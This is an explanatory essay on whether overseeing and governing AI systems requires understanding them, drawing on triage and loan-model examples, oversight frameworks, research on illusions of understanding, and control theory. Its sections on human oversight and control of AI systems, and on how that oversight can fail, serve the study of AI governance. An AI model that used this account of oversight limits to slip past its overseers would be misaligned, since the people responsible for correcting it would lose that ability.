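# Does governing an AI system require understanding it?

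## Using, overseeing and governing a system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now rank emergency patients by urgency, match applicants to jobs and write software. Most people who rely on these systems could not explain how they work, and even the engineers who built the most capable ones could not fully explain them. Lawmakers have responded by requiring people to oversee some AI systems, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk uses. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) interpret this requirement as a guard against the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Whether the overseers must understand the systems is contested. If they must, and nobody understands the systems well enough, then the oversight is mostly a formality.

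People disagree about whether governing an AI system requires understanding it partly because they have different roles in mind. Using a system, checking it and deciding whether to allow its sale are different jobs, and they may well require different knowledge. A hospital's purchase of an AI tool for its emergency department involves all three.

### Five people around one triage tool

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency as they arrive, usually by a nurse. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a qualitative study, reports that weighing the complaint, vital signs and medical history takes three to five minutes.

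*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023 to help nurses triage patients. It uses ten kinds of data that staff already collect on arrival: age, sex, how the patient got there, five vital signs, the main complaint and any active medical problems. A machine-learning model specific to the site uses these data to compute three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the patient. If either of the first two probabilities passes a set threshold, the tool recommends one of the two most urgent levels on a five-level scale. Otherwise the probability of admission guides the choice among the lower three. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen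 within seconds, with a short explanation in ordinary language, and the nurse may follow it or choose another level. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai were also piloting such a tool in the summer of 2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, a survey of their staff.

Suppose, then, that a hospital buys a tool like this.

The nurse *uses* the tool. Using a system here means employing it to reach one's own goals and judging it by whether the result serves them. The nurse's goal is to get the patient at the desk to the right place in time. The nurse uses the tool for one patient at a time and may never learn what happened to a particular patient afterwards.

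A senior doctor signs off the triage levels, reviewing doubtful cases during the shift and a sample of the rest afterwards. This is *oversight*, which means monitoring a system and stepping in to prevent or correct harm. The doctor has to check whether the levels that the nurse and the tool produce together are right, even when everyone at the desk is satisfied with them.

The hospital *operates* the tool (EU law calls such an organisation the "deployer"). It decides which desks get the tool, who trains the staff, who does the checking and when to switch it off. It can also see patterns that nobody at the desk can measure. In the departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after the tool was introduced, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. The departments handled 9.6% more visits, and revenue rose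 by $15.4 million. Some of the authors work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer, so the benefit figures call for some caution. Even if accurate, they don't show whether the extra patients placed in the two least urgent levels belonged there. A study by Taylor and colleagues, summarised in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026), is more relevant to that question. It found that nurses with an AI triage tool identified patients in need of critical care more accurately. But a hospital has its own reasons to like shorter stays, and it is responsible for noticing when a tool it profits from goes wrong.

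The developer (the "provider" in EU law) chose which outcomes to predict and which data to use, trained the model, and can retrain it if its performance declines. The developer probably knows more than anyone else about the system's design, but less than most others involved about how people use it in their daily work.

*Governance* means deciding what a system may do, what evidence is needed to allow it, and who answers for it. Regulators do this without meeting patients. The AI Act's Annex III, for instance, lists emergency triage systems as high-risk uses. Hospitals also do some of this work, as in a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues where a committee restricts an AI tool to certain groups of patients.

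Getting good evidence is the hard part of a regulator's job. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. For four studies of adult emergency patients, they found a pooled AUC of 0.874. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated above one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but someone still has to choose the threshold above which a patient is seen sooner. A lower threshold catches more of the very sick but also raises more false alarms. In the reviewers' exploratory modelling, AI-assisted triage led to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and 45 to 120 more needless escalations. These figures are projections from assumptions, and nobody has observed them in a hospital. The reviewers conclude that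 the models are promising but have not been shown to be ready for routine use, because too few studies test a model away from the place where it was developed or report how well its probabilities match real frequencies. Whether catching 12 more cases justifies 120 more false alarms depends on values and hospital capacity, and a complete account of the model's inner workings would not settle it.

### Oversight and control

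The word missing so far is *control*, and the literature does not agree on how it relates to oversight.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that policy documents use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and they propose a distinction. Control is operational, happens before or while a system acts, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either a matter of management and policy or something that happens after the fact, and it often works by finding failures, repairing the damage or giving someone a reason to do better next time. Their example of control without human monitoring is a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to follow, so engineers fix its limits in advance. Reviewing last month's decisions and reversing the bad ones would be oversight. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm has to work through some control, because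 detecting a problem doesn't stop it.

Gaube and colleagues use a different framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They separate a *task layer*, where people and an AI system do the work, from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. They then divide the oversight layer by time and purpose. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. At the hospital, the doctor who changes a level during the shift carries out real-time oversight, a developer who watches for a slow decline in accuracy carries out systemic oversight, and a compliance officer who can demand retraining carries out compliance oversight.

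A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report before it reaches the patient's file is practising oversight on the Dagstuhl account, but the correction looks like control on Manheim and Homewood's definitions. They blur the distinction between oversight and control somewhat by also describing "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when needed. They also concede that the label can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of a production line is part of the system if the firm describes line and inspector as one unit, and an outside overseer if it describes them as two. Similarly, one can treat the nurse and the tool as a single triage system with a control inside it, or treat the tool alone as the system and the nurse as a check on it.

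The two accounts are reasonably compatible if control is a power and oversight is a job. On this reading, control is the ability to make a system do what one wants and to limit or stop its other behaviour. The developer exercises it by training the system, the hospital by switching the tool off, and the nurse by choosing another level. Overseers need some of that power to do their job. An overseer who sees a problem but cannot act on it has what Gaube and colleagues describe as responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. They add that a person can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough influence to carry it out.

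*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, treats oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to someone and train that person for it. The report therefore does not count a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot as that chatbot's overseer. But the framework defines roles, and one person can hold two. A legal scholar's contribution to the report notes that an employee who uses an AI system at work can also be its overseer under the AI Act. If the hospital tells its triage nurses to catch the tool's mistakes, each nurse is both a user and an overseer.

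### Why learned systems are opaque

A hospital's billing program follows rules that programmers wrote, so if it charges someone twice, a programmer can look for the faulty line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred experts, explains how machine learning produces behaviour differently in the large models behind today's chatbots. Such a model is a network of simple processing units in layers, joined by connections whose strengths are called "weights". During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it does better on the examples. Engineers choose the examples, the general shape of the network and the adjustment procedure, but not what any particular weight will contribute. In an image model, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to faces, though no engineer wrote a rule for either.

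A trained AI system works, but it consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei, who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, compares the training process to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but not the exact shape. He writes that when such a system summarises a financial document, its makers don't know precisely why it picks one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Researchers have made some progress at looking inside. They have traced how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and they have found over 30 million internal patterns that stand for concepts in one mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.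 In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

A triage model with ten kinds of input is simpler than a chatbot, and its developers can find out more about how it works. In the study by Levin and colleagues, nurses saw explanations that assigned each input a share of the score, so a nurse might read that low blood oxygen raised the risk. These explanations show which inputs affected the score, but not whether the pattern the model learned from past patients is medically sound. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold what they do know from hospitals. Opacity is therefore best thought of as relative to a person, so that a system is opaque to someone who cannot know or follow its relevant workings. The same tool can be opaque to the nurse for lack of training, to the hospital because of trade secrecy,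 and partly to the developer because nobody fully understands how it works.

### Two arguments about understanding

If even the makers have gaps, a demand that nurses and doctors understand AI may look hopeless, or unnecessary. The argument from cars and animals holds that it is unnecessary:

1. People control cars and animals without knowing the mechanisms that make them move.
2. AI systems are like cars and animals in the relevant respect.
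3. So users need not understand AI systems to control them.

The argument from detection runs the other way:

1. Oversight means detecting and correcting wrong conduct.
2. Nobody can detect what they cannot recognise as wrong.
3. So oversight needs understanding.

Few people would dispute that drivers get by without knowing how engines work. Amodei gives other examples, listing economies and the development of the human brain among the things that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. But he considers it basically unacceptable to stay ignorant of how very powerful AI works. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, and in particular on the words "relevant respect". A car might resemble an AI system in having a hidden mechanism but differ from it in how predictably it responds, or in whether an engineer understands the mechanism even if the driver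 doesn't.

Manheim and Homewood defend something close to the argument from detection. They hold that the ability to detect failures is the one thing every form of oversight needs. Adding reviewers does not remove this need, they explain, because a second reviewer may catch an error that the first missed through tiredness, but not if both lack the understanding to recognise that type of error. The argument does not specify how much one has to know to recognise an error. In one of their own examples, a speedometer lets a driver notice excessive speed more accurately than the senses do. The driver needs to know the speed limit and how to read a dial, but not how the engine produces the speed.

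"Understand" may therefore mean different things in the two arguments. In the argument from cars and animals, it means knowing the mechanism. In the argument from detection, it could mean only knowing the work well enough to tell a good result from a bad one, or it could mean much more. A nurse who has never heard of weights can see that a grey, sweating man with chest pain does not belong in the second-lowest level, while an engineer who knows the network's design might miss the error.

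The arguments don't apply to two separate groups, users who need not understand the system and overseers who must. The nurse belongs to both groups, and some errors can't be seen in any single case. Suppose the tool rates older women slightly too low, but each recommendation is still defensible. A nurse with excellent judgement could work with it for a year without ever objecting, and so could the doctor who signs off.

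## Kinds of understanding

Four kinds of understanding matter for oversight, and a person can have some without the others. For example, to notice that a triage tool rates older women slightly too low, a nurse would need to know how it behaves across thousands of patients. An analyst could learn that from a spreadsheet of the tool's past recommendations, without examining the model's internals.

*Mechanistic understanding* is knowing how a system's parts produce its behaviour. *Behavioural understanding* is knowing what a system will do in which conditions, without knowing why. *Task understanding* is knowing the work well enough to tell a good result from a bad one. *Boundary awareness* is recognising that a case is beyond what the system or the overseer can reliably handle.

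### Four questions about a loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate, from an application for a personal loan, the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 8%. The model gives 9% to a woman whose earnings fell for ten months two years ago, while she was on parental leave.

| Kind of understanding | A question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Through which steps inside the model did the ten-month dip raise her score? |
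| Behavioural | If she asked for £8,000 instead of £10,000, would her score fall below 8%? |
| Task | Does a dip in earnings during parental leave make someone a worse risk now? |
| Boundary awareness | Is she so unlike the bank's past borrowers that nobody should rely on the score, or on a loan officer's hunch about it? |

The bank can find out how the model scores the smaller loan by entering £8,000, but not why the score changed. An engineer who traces the calculation learns how the dip raised the score, but not whether people who have come back from leave repay their loans. An experienced loan officer may know that they do, without knowing how the model will score an £8,000 loan. They could all miss that the bank had lent to only a handful of parents on leave when the developer trained the model, and that the 9% is therefore based on very little data.

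The separation between mechanistic and behavioural understanding is more practical than logical. Someone who knew every step inside the model could in principle work out its response to any application, so complete mechanistic understanding would include behavioural understanding. But nobody does this by hand for a large model, and running the program is quicker. Boundary awareness seems to be part of behavioural understanding, since knowing how a system behaves includes knowing where that knowledge stops. It has its own name here because people can have the relevant information and fail to apply it. For example, a loan officer may have read that the developer tested the model only on salaried employees and still accept its score for a freelance musician. Boundary awareness also includes officers' awareness of their own limits, which they cannot learn from information about the model.

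### Mechanism and purpose

Psychologists and philosophers make a similar distinction between knowing how something works and knowing what it is for. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, use the example of an alarm clock, whose beep can be explained mechanistically, by a circuit closing, or functionally, by the need to wake its owner. The owner can be satisfied with the functional explanation without learning whether the insides are electronic or pneumatic. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld are confident that mechanistic and functional understanding have different objects, and more tentative about whether they are different kinds of mental relation to the world. The first claim is enough for questions about oversight, because if the objects differ, a person can understand one without the other.

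Functional understanding doesn't match any single row of the table. It overlaps with behavioural understanding because it supports predictions, as when the owner sets the clock for seven and expects it to ring at seven. But it also includes a standard for judging performance. Anyone who knows that the clock is for waking people can judge whether it did that well, whereas Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out that a causal process has no such standard. This is a good reason to think that even a complete map of a model's internals isn't enough for task understanding. The standard also depends on a point of view. A fawn's spots are good camouflage for the fawn, but they make hunting harder for the mountain lion. Similarly, a loan model that turns away many people who would have repaid may suit a cautious bank but treat applicants badly, so two overseers who agree on all the facts about it could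 still disagree about whether it works.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, beginning with his 1971 paper *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* works from the thing's components and the laws of physics. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that it has a certain design and will work as designed, as most people do with alarm clocks. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats it as an agent with beliefs and goals and expects it to do what makes sense given those. People do this when they expect a chess program to take an undefended queen, and riders and dog owners do much the same with their animals.

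The design stance saves effort because it skips the mechanism, but it depends on the thing having the design that the user assumes. That assumption is less reliable for a learned model, whose rules nobody designed, than for a clock. The bank's model might have learned to penalise any break in earnings because most breaks in the training data were due to lost jobs. In that case, a loan officer who reasoned only from the model's purpose would wrongly expect parental leave to make no difference to the score.

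An experiment by Lombrozo and Gwynne, which Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld summarise, suggests that people can also go wrong by assuming that things with the same purpose are alike in other ways. Participants read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckles come from a particular gene and attract butterflies that pollinate it. Those who explained the speckles by their purpose were more likely than the others to expect a different butterfly-attracting plant to share further features of the speckles, such as high contrast, and less likely to expect this of a different plant with the same gene. If people reason this way about software too, which the experiment didn't test, a bank's staff may expect a new loan model to behave like the old one because both do the same job, even if their internal workings have nothing in common.

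### Partial transparency

Mechanistic understanding can be partial. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, proposed a strict definition of opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all the elements of it that matter for knowing the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. A calculation with billions of steps is essentially opaque to any human, because nobody lives long enough to check the steps one at a time.

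By this definition almost every machine is opaque to almost everyone, since one missing element is enough. So knowing that a system is opaque to its overseer doesn't help us much in judging whether the overseer can do the job. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) is more useful because it distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about the system. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with the actual data and hardware.

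At the bank, functional transparency would include knowing the rule that the model has learned about breaks in earnings. For large learned models, the learned rule is usually the part that nobody knows. But many failures have nothing to do with it. If a faulty line of code treats some applicants' monthly income as their yearly income, a programmer can find the error by reading the code. If a credit agency sent an empty file on Tuesday and the model scored everyone as though they had no debts, staff can find the problem in Tuesday's logs. The bank can keep logs whether or not anyone can state the learned rule. A demand for "transparency" that doesn't specify the kind could easily produce a long document about the algorithm when the bank needed the logs.

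### What steering a system requires

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that knowing that one thing causes another means knowing that an intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention doesn't affect the second by any other route. A falling barometer comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain, so the reading doesn't cause the storm. On this view, causal knowledge consists of answers to questions of the form "what would happen if this were changed?"

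Behavioural understanding of a loan model means knowing what changes its scores, whereas task understanding means knowing what affects whether borrowers repay. Suppose people who apply at three in the morning default more often, and a bank's model has learned this pattern. Changing the time on an application would then change its score, but persuading an applicant to wait until noon would presumably not make them any more able to repay. An overseer who confused the two kinds of understanding might coach applicants into better scores and believe that the loans had become safer.

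Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, builds on Woodward's idea and argues that understanding is an ability, not a feeling or an inner picture. It consists of knowledge about what depends on what, and people show it by successfully interacting with a thing, predicting it, or explaining it. Other things being equal, a wider range of control means deeper understanding. But he doesn't make control the final test, since people can also understand past events and stars, which they can't control. He allows that a person may interact with something successfully, or predict it, without being able to put the knowledge into words, and he thinks only science always requires putting it into words.

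If this is right, control with no understanding at all is close to a contradiction. A person who can reliably choose what a system does by choosing what to change can already answer some what-if questions about it, at least through their actions. Control without *mechanistic* understanding, however, is common. Ylikoski's example is the personal computer, which most people use without grasping its internal workings, though they still understand something about it. The premise of the argument from cars and animals, that drivers and riders need not know the mechanism, can therefore be true. But it doesn't follow that they need not understand what they control, because they plainly understand quite a lot about how it responds.

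A driver who can't explain what she does at the wheel still knows something about the car, though one could object that she has only a skill, and that a skill is not knowledge. Gilbert Ryle argued against this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he distinguished *knowing how* to do something from *knowing that* something is so. Many people argue or cook well but could not state the rules they follow. Ryle also argued that consulting a rule can't be what makes every act intelligent, because people can consult a rule well or badly, so each consultation would need an earlier one, and so on without end. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is a case of knowing a fact, roughly the fact that a certain way of acting is a way to do it. Philosophers still argue about this, but the dispute makes little difference here because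 the driver's skill is knowledge on either view.

### The clerk who presses the right button

A harder case is a clerk at the bank whose only instruction is to press the left button whenever an amber light comes on. The clerk doesn't know that the light marks doubtful scores or that the button sends the application to a senior officer. Every doubtful application still reaches a senior officer, so the clerk seems to control the process without understanding any of it.

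William James compared a lover with iron filings, a comparison Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote for a different purpose. Filings move straight towards a magnet, and if someone puts up a wall they stay pressed against it. Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet, because his goal is fixed but his route can change. The clerk is like the filings in that only the route is fixed. If an electrician swaps the buttons overnight, the clerk will keep pressing the left one, and doubtful applications will go wherever it now sends them. Ryle made a related distinction between drill, which produces the same performance every time, and training, which leaves a person able to adjust the next performance in the light of the last.

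So the clerk doesn't really control the process. Whoever wrote the instruction does, and that person knew what the light meant and what the button did, and acts through the clerk. If the clerk had noticed that applications disappear from the queue after a press and stay there otherwise, they could answer one what-if question, namely what happens to an application if they press the button. That would be a little understanding, and it would give the clerk a little control.

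Control requires causal knowledge somewhere in the arrangement, but not necessarily in the person operating the controls. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and understands nothing, though there are theorems about how far a good regulator must mirror the thing it regulates. Organisations routinely use such arrangements, often sensibly. A guard with orders to press a red button when an alarm sounds needs very little understanding, provided that the people who wrote the orders foresaw the situations in which the alarm would sound. The arrangement breaks down in situations they didn't foresee, which are also the situations in which a bank or a hospital would most want a human at the controls. An overseer who works by rote adds nothing there, because either someone else has the knowledge the case requires or nobody does.

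### How well people judge their own understanding

Research on the *illusion of explanatory depth* suggests that asking overseers what they understand is a poor way for an organisation to find out, at least when it comes to how mechanisms work.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the term in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. The experimenters taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Ylikoski, who describes new ratings after each of these stages,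 reports that the ratings dropped sharply and that participants were often shocked at how little they knew. People judged their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately.

The drop in ratings is an imperfect measure of ignorance. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three studies that people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain one thing may make people more modest about their knowledge in general, so a lower rating for zippers doesn't prove that they found a specific gap in what they know about zippers. Tests of performance are better evidence. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites work by Lawson in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals,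 chain and frame, though many of them could presumably ride one.

Zemla and Corral ran their own experiments on why people overrate their understanding. They suspected that people asked how well they understand "how a stapler works" partly answer an easier question, about how to use a stapler. In one experiment, 329 undergraduates rated their understanding of 41 devices on a seven-point scale. Those who saw pictures of the whole devices gave an average rating of 5.37, and those who saw the parts exposed gave 4.22. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except the spray bottle. The exposed parts might have lowered ratings simply because people didn't recognise them, so a second experiment, with 381 undergraduates, used no pictures. Before rating the devices, some answered unrelated true-or-false questions about mechanisms (how scars heal, for instance) and others answered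 questions about purposes. Ratings averaged 4.84 after the mechanism questions and 5.10 after the purpose questions, a small difference. People who got neither set of questions averaged 5.11. This fits the idea that people think about use and purpose by default, although Zemla and Corral warn against relying on the absence of a difference. They also concede that the mechanism questions were harder and may simply have lowered people's confidence.

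For oversight, the existence of this confusion matters more than its exact size. When a bank asks its loan officers whether they understand the scoring model, a sincere "yes" is weak evidence of mechanistic understanding, because it may mean only that they know which screen to open and what the number is for. Rewording the question can help a bit. Zemla and Corral report that Alter and colleagues found a smaller illusion when they asked how the parts of a pen enable it to work than when they asked how a pen works. Asking about procedures should help more, since people judge their knowledge of procedures fairly well, so "could you override a score right now?" is a better question than "do you understand the model?"

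A low rating of one's own understanding can also mislead. The students who saw the stapler in pieces were no worse at stapling. A loan officer who has just attended a lecture on neural networks may report less understanding than a colleague who skipped it, yet be at least as good at catching bad decisions. An organisation that removed overseers for admitting they don't know how the system works might lose some of its more careful ones.

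Several features of an overseer's position seem likely to inflate the answers further. Zemla and Corral review studies in which people thought they understood something better when they heard that scientists understood it, or when they had internet access. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the same concern about access to answers from an AI. In another of the reviewed studies, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". Training sessions that show a system running smoothly could easily have the same effect on overseers. Being in charge seems to matter less. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, ran three studies with a total of 607 participants and found that power made people more overconfident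 in general but had only a small effect on the illusion of understanding. None of these experiments tested people who oversee AI systems, so applying the results to them is a small extrapolation.

Having people show what they know is safer. To test behavioural understanding, the bank could give its loan officers old applications with one detail changed and ask which way the score will move. To test task understanding, it could mix in decisions that later turned out badly. It could also add a few applicants of a kind the developer never tested, to see whether anyone questions the score. Finally, it could ask the officers to write out how the model gets from an application to a score. Most would fail, though that may not matter for a loan officer.

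Developers have the same problem in a worse form. Ylikoski suspects that working scientists are prone to the illusion, though he offers this as a hypothesis for testing. Two of his reasons apply directly to people who build AI. First, Rozenblit and Keil's participants could check themselves against an expert's explanation, but no such explanation exists at the edge of research. Second, scientists divide up the work, so each has to judge the understanding of colleagues in other specialities, often by reputation. An engineer who says that the team understands its model is likewise partly vouching for other people's knowledge, and nobody has an expert explanation to check that knowledge against.

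## Whether control requires a model of the system

A bank whose loan officers can't explain its scoring model will want to know whether this makes them worse at controlling it. Two bodies of research bear on this question. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, have tried since the 1950s to prove what a successful controller must have in common with the system it controls. Psychologists have taught people to run simulated factories and control panels, some with an explanation of how these work and some without, and compared their performance. The theorems prove less than the titles of the papers suggest, and the experimental results vary with the task.

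### Having enough responses

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented one of the oldest results as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of a table. The other, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome.

Suppose a ferry is crossing a river to a landing stage. The current will push it 0, 10, 20 or 30 metres downstream, all equally likely. The skipper can see how strong the current is but can steer only straight across or towards a point 20 metres upstream of the stage. The entries below show how many metres downstream of the stage the ferry lands, with a minus sign for upstream.

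| Push of the current | Steer straight | Steer upstream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 |

The skipper does best to steer straight in the two weaker currents and upstream in the two stronger ones. The ferry then lands at the stage half the time and 10 metres below it the other half. No plan can land it at the same spot every time, because all four entries in each column differ. Each way of steering can therefore bring the ferry to a given spot in at most one of the four currents, and the two ways together can do so in at most two.

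A choice among four equally likely possibilities amounts to 2 bits of information, and a choice between two amounts to 1 bit. The ferry faces 2 bits of disturbance with 1 bit of response, which leaves at least 1 bit of variation in the outcome. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* is the general version:

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

Here $V_O$, $V_D$ and $V_R$ are the varieties, in bits, of the outcomes, disturbances and responses. The law holds if, under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. In the ferry example, this means that anyone who knew how the skipper steered and where the ferry landed could work out the current, so those two facts together carry at least 2 bits. The steering carries at most 1 bit, so the landing place must carry at least 1.

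Ashby stressed that no invention could overturn the law of requisite variety, because it only describes how one can arrange entries in a table. But the law has an important proviso that people tend to drop. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects to the popular version, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. A bacterium searching for food can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet this is usually enough to get it through a complicated environment. Surroundings often absorb some of the disturbance themselves, and Ashby's fuller version of the law subtracts that amount too. If the landing stage were 10 metres long, the skipper's two ways of steering would be enough.

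People can sometimes oversee an AI system that has more possible behaviours than they have responses, because the law's proviso may not hold when they can stop or ignore the system. If a nurse can disregard a triage tool and assess the patient unaided, that single response gives the same result whether the tool's recommendation was too high, too low or nonsensical. The law more plausibly rules out oversight when the consequences of stopping depend on the moment. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction) might be halfway through moving a hospital's patient records.

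A regulator needs information about the disturbances it has to counter. Ashby argued that it can't remove more disturbance than its capacity to receive and pass on information allows. One of his examples is a railway signalman who knows there is fog but doesn't know where the trains are. A doctor who can change any triage level is in a similar position if the screen doesn't show the vital signs used to set the levels.

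### The good regulator theorem

The ferry skipper needs enough responses and a view of the river, but it isn't yet clear whether the skipper also needs to know how the river works. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to settle this kind of question in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator takes an action, and the state and the action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by the *entropy* of the outcome, the average information, in bits, gained by learning what happened. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other would give a lower entropy. According to their theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state.

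The online explainer *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works through a case with three states and three actions. The same pattern could describe a greenhouse where frost, cloud and sun are equally likely.

| | Frost | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the heater | right | too hot | too hot |
| Shut the vents | too cold | right | too hot |
| Open the vents | too cold | right | right |

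Suppose that on frosty mornings the gardener tosses a coin to choose between turning on the heater and shutting the vents, but picks a suitable action in other weather. The temperature will be right five times in six and too cold once in six, so its entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the gardener always turns on the heater in frost, the entropy falls to zero.

Conant and Ashby's proof generalises this. Suppose a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. It could shift its choices in that state towards whichever outcome is more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and so lower its entropy, which means the original regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. For example, a gardener could toss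 a coin to decide what to do with the vents on cloudy mornings. Conant and Ashby consider this randomness needless complexity, and the "simplest" regulators are those without it.

The result is a rule, such as turning on the heater in frost, shutting the vents under cloud and opening them in sun. This assignment of actions to states is all that "model" means in the theorem. A gardener could follow the rule from a card on the wall without knowing that vents let out warm air. In some setups, one action is right in every state. If shutting the vents were right in all weather, the simplest optimal regulator would shut them every day, and the explainer reasonably denies that such a regulator models anything.

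Conant and Ashby wrote that the theorem had made model-building compulsory for designers of regulators, and that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. But the proof doesn't deal with learning. It compares finished rules for acting, and leaves out how a regulator arrives at them or what happens inside it when it follows them. It also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and it covers only optimal regulators, so it doesn't apply to a gardener who gets the temperature right nine days in ten. Its measure of success, low entropy, is also odd, because a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit would do very well by it.

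### Versions that require more of a model

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, tried to repair the good regulator theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His first repair allows for a regulator with incomplete information and a goal of its own. If it chooses optimally and without needless variation, it will treat two observations differently only if they justify different beliefs about the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post, proves the same for regulators that minimise entropy. In both cases the regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out how probable each state was and then acted on that, though it could just be looking up each action in a long list of observations and actions.

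Wentworth's second repair gives conditions under which the regulator must store a model. The idea is similar to a doctor leaving a note at the end of a night shift for a colleague who will decide about treatment. If the colleague only has to decide whether the patient may eat, one word is enough. If later news could raise almost any question about the patient, the note must contain everything from the night that could matter to any of those questions. Wentworth requires that the decisions be optimal, that information arrive in at least two batches, and that the regulator keep as little as possible from the first. He also requires that, for any two different beliefs the first batch might justify, some later message would make the best action under one differ from the best action under the other. The regulator must then store something that corresponds exactly to the probabilities that the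 first batch justifies for the states of the system. This is much closer to what people normally call a model, but few real overseers meet the conditions exactly.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that every successful regulator can be interpreted as having a model, in a weaker sense of "model" than usual. They consider an agent and an environment that affect each other step by step, and an observer who decides which joint states of the two are good. The agent is a good regulator if the pair, once inside some set of good joint states, never leaves it. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with that internal state. These beliefs stay true because the pair never leaves the set, and they change with each sensor reading in a way that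 a careful reasoner's beliefs could.

A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees has beliefs in this sense, and so does a doorstop, though its single belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues' theorem makes it true that every good regulator has a model, but nobody could use it to decide how much a hospital's staff should know.

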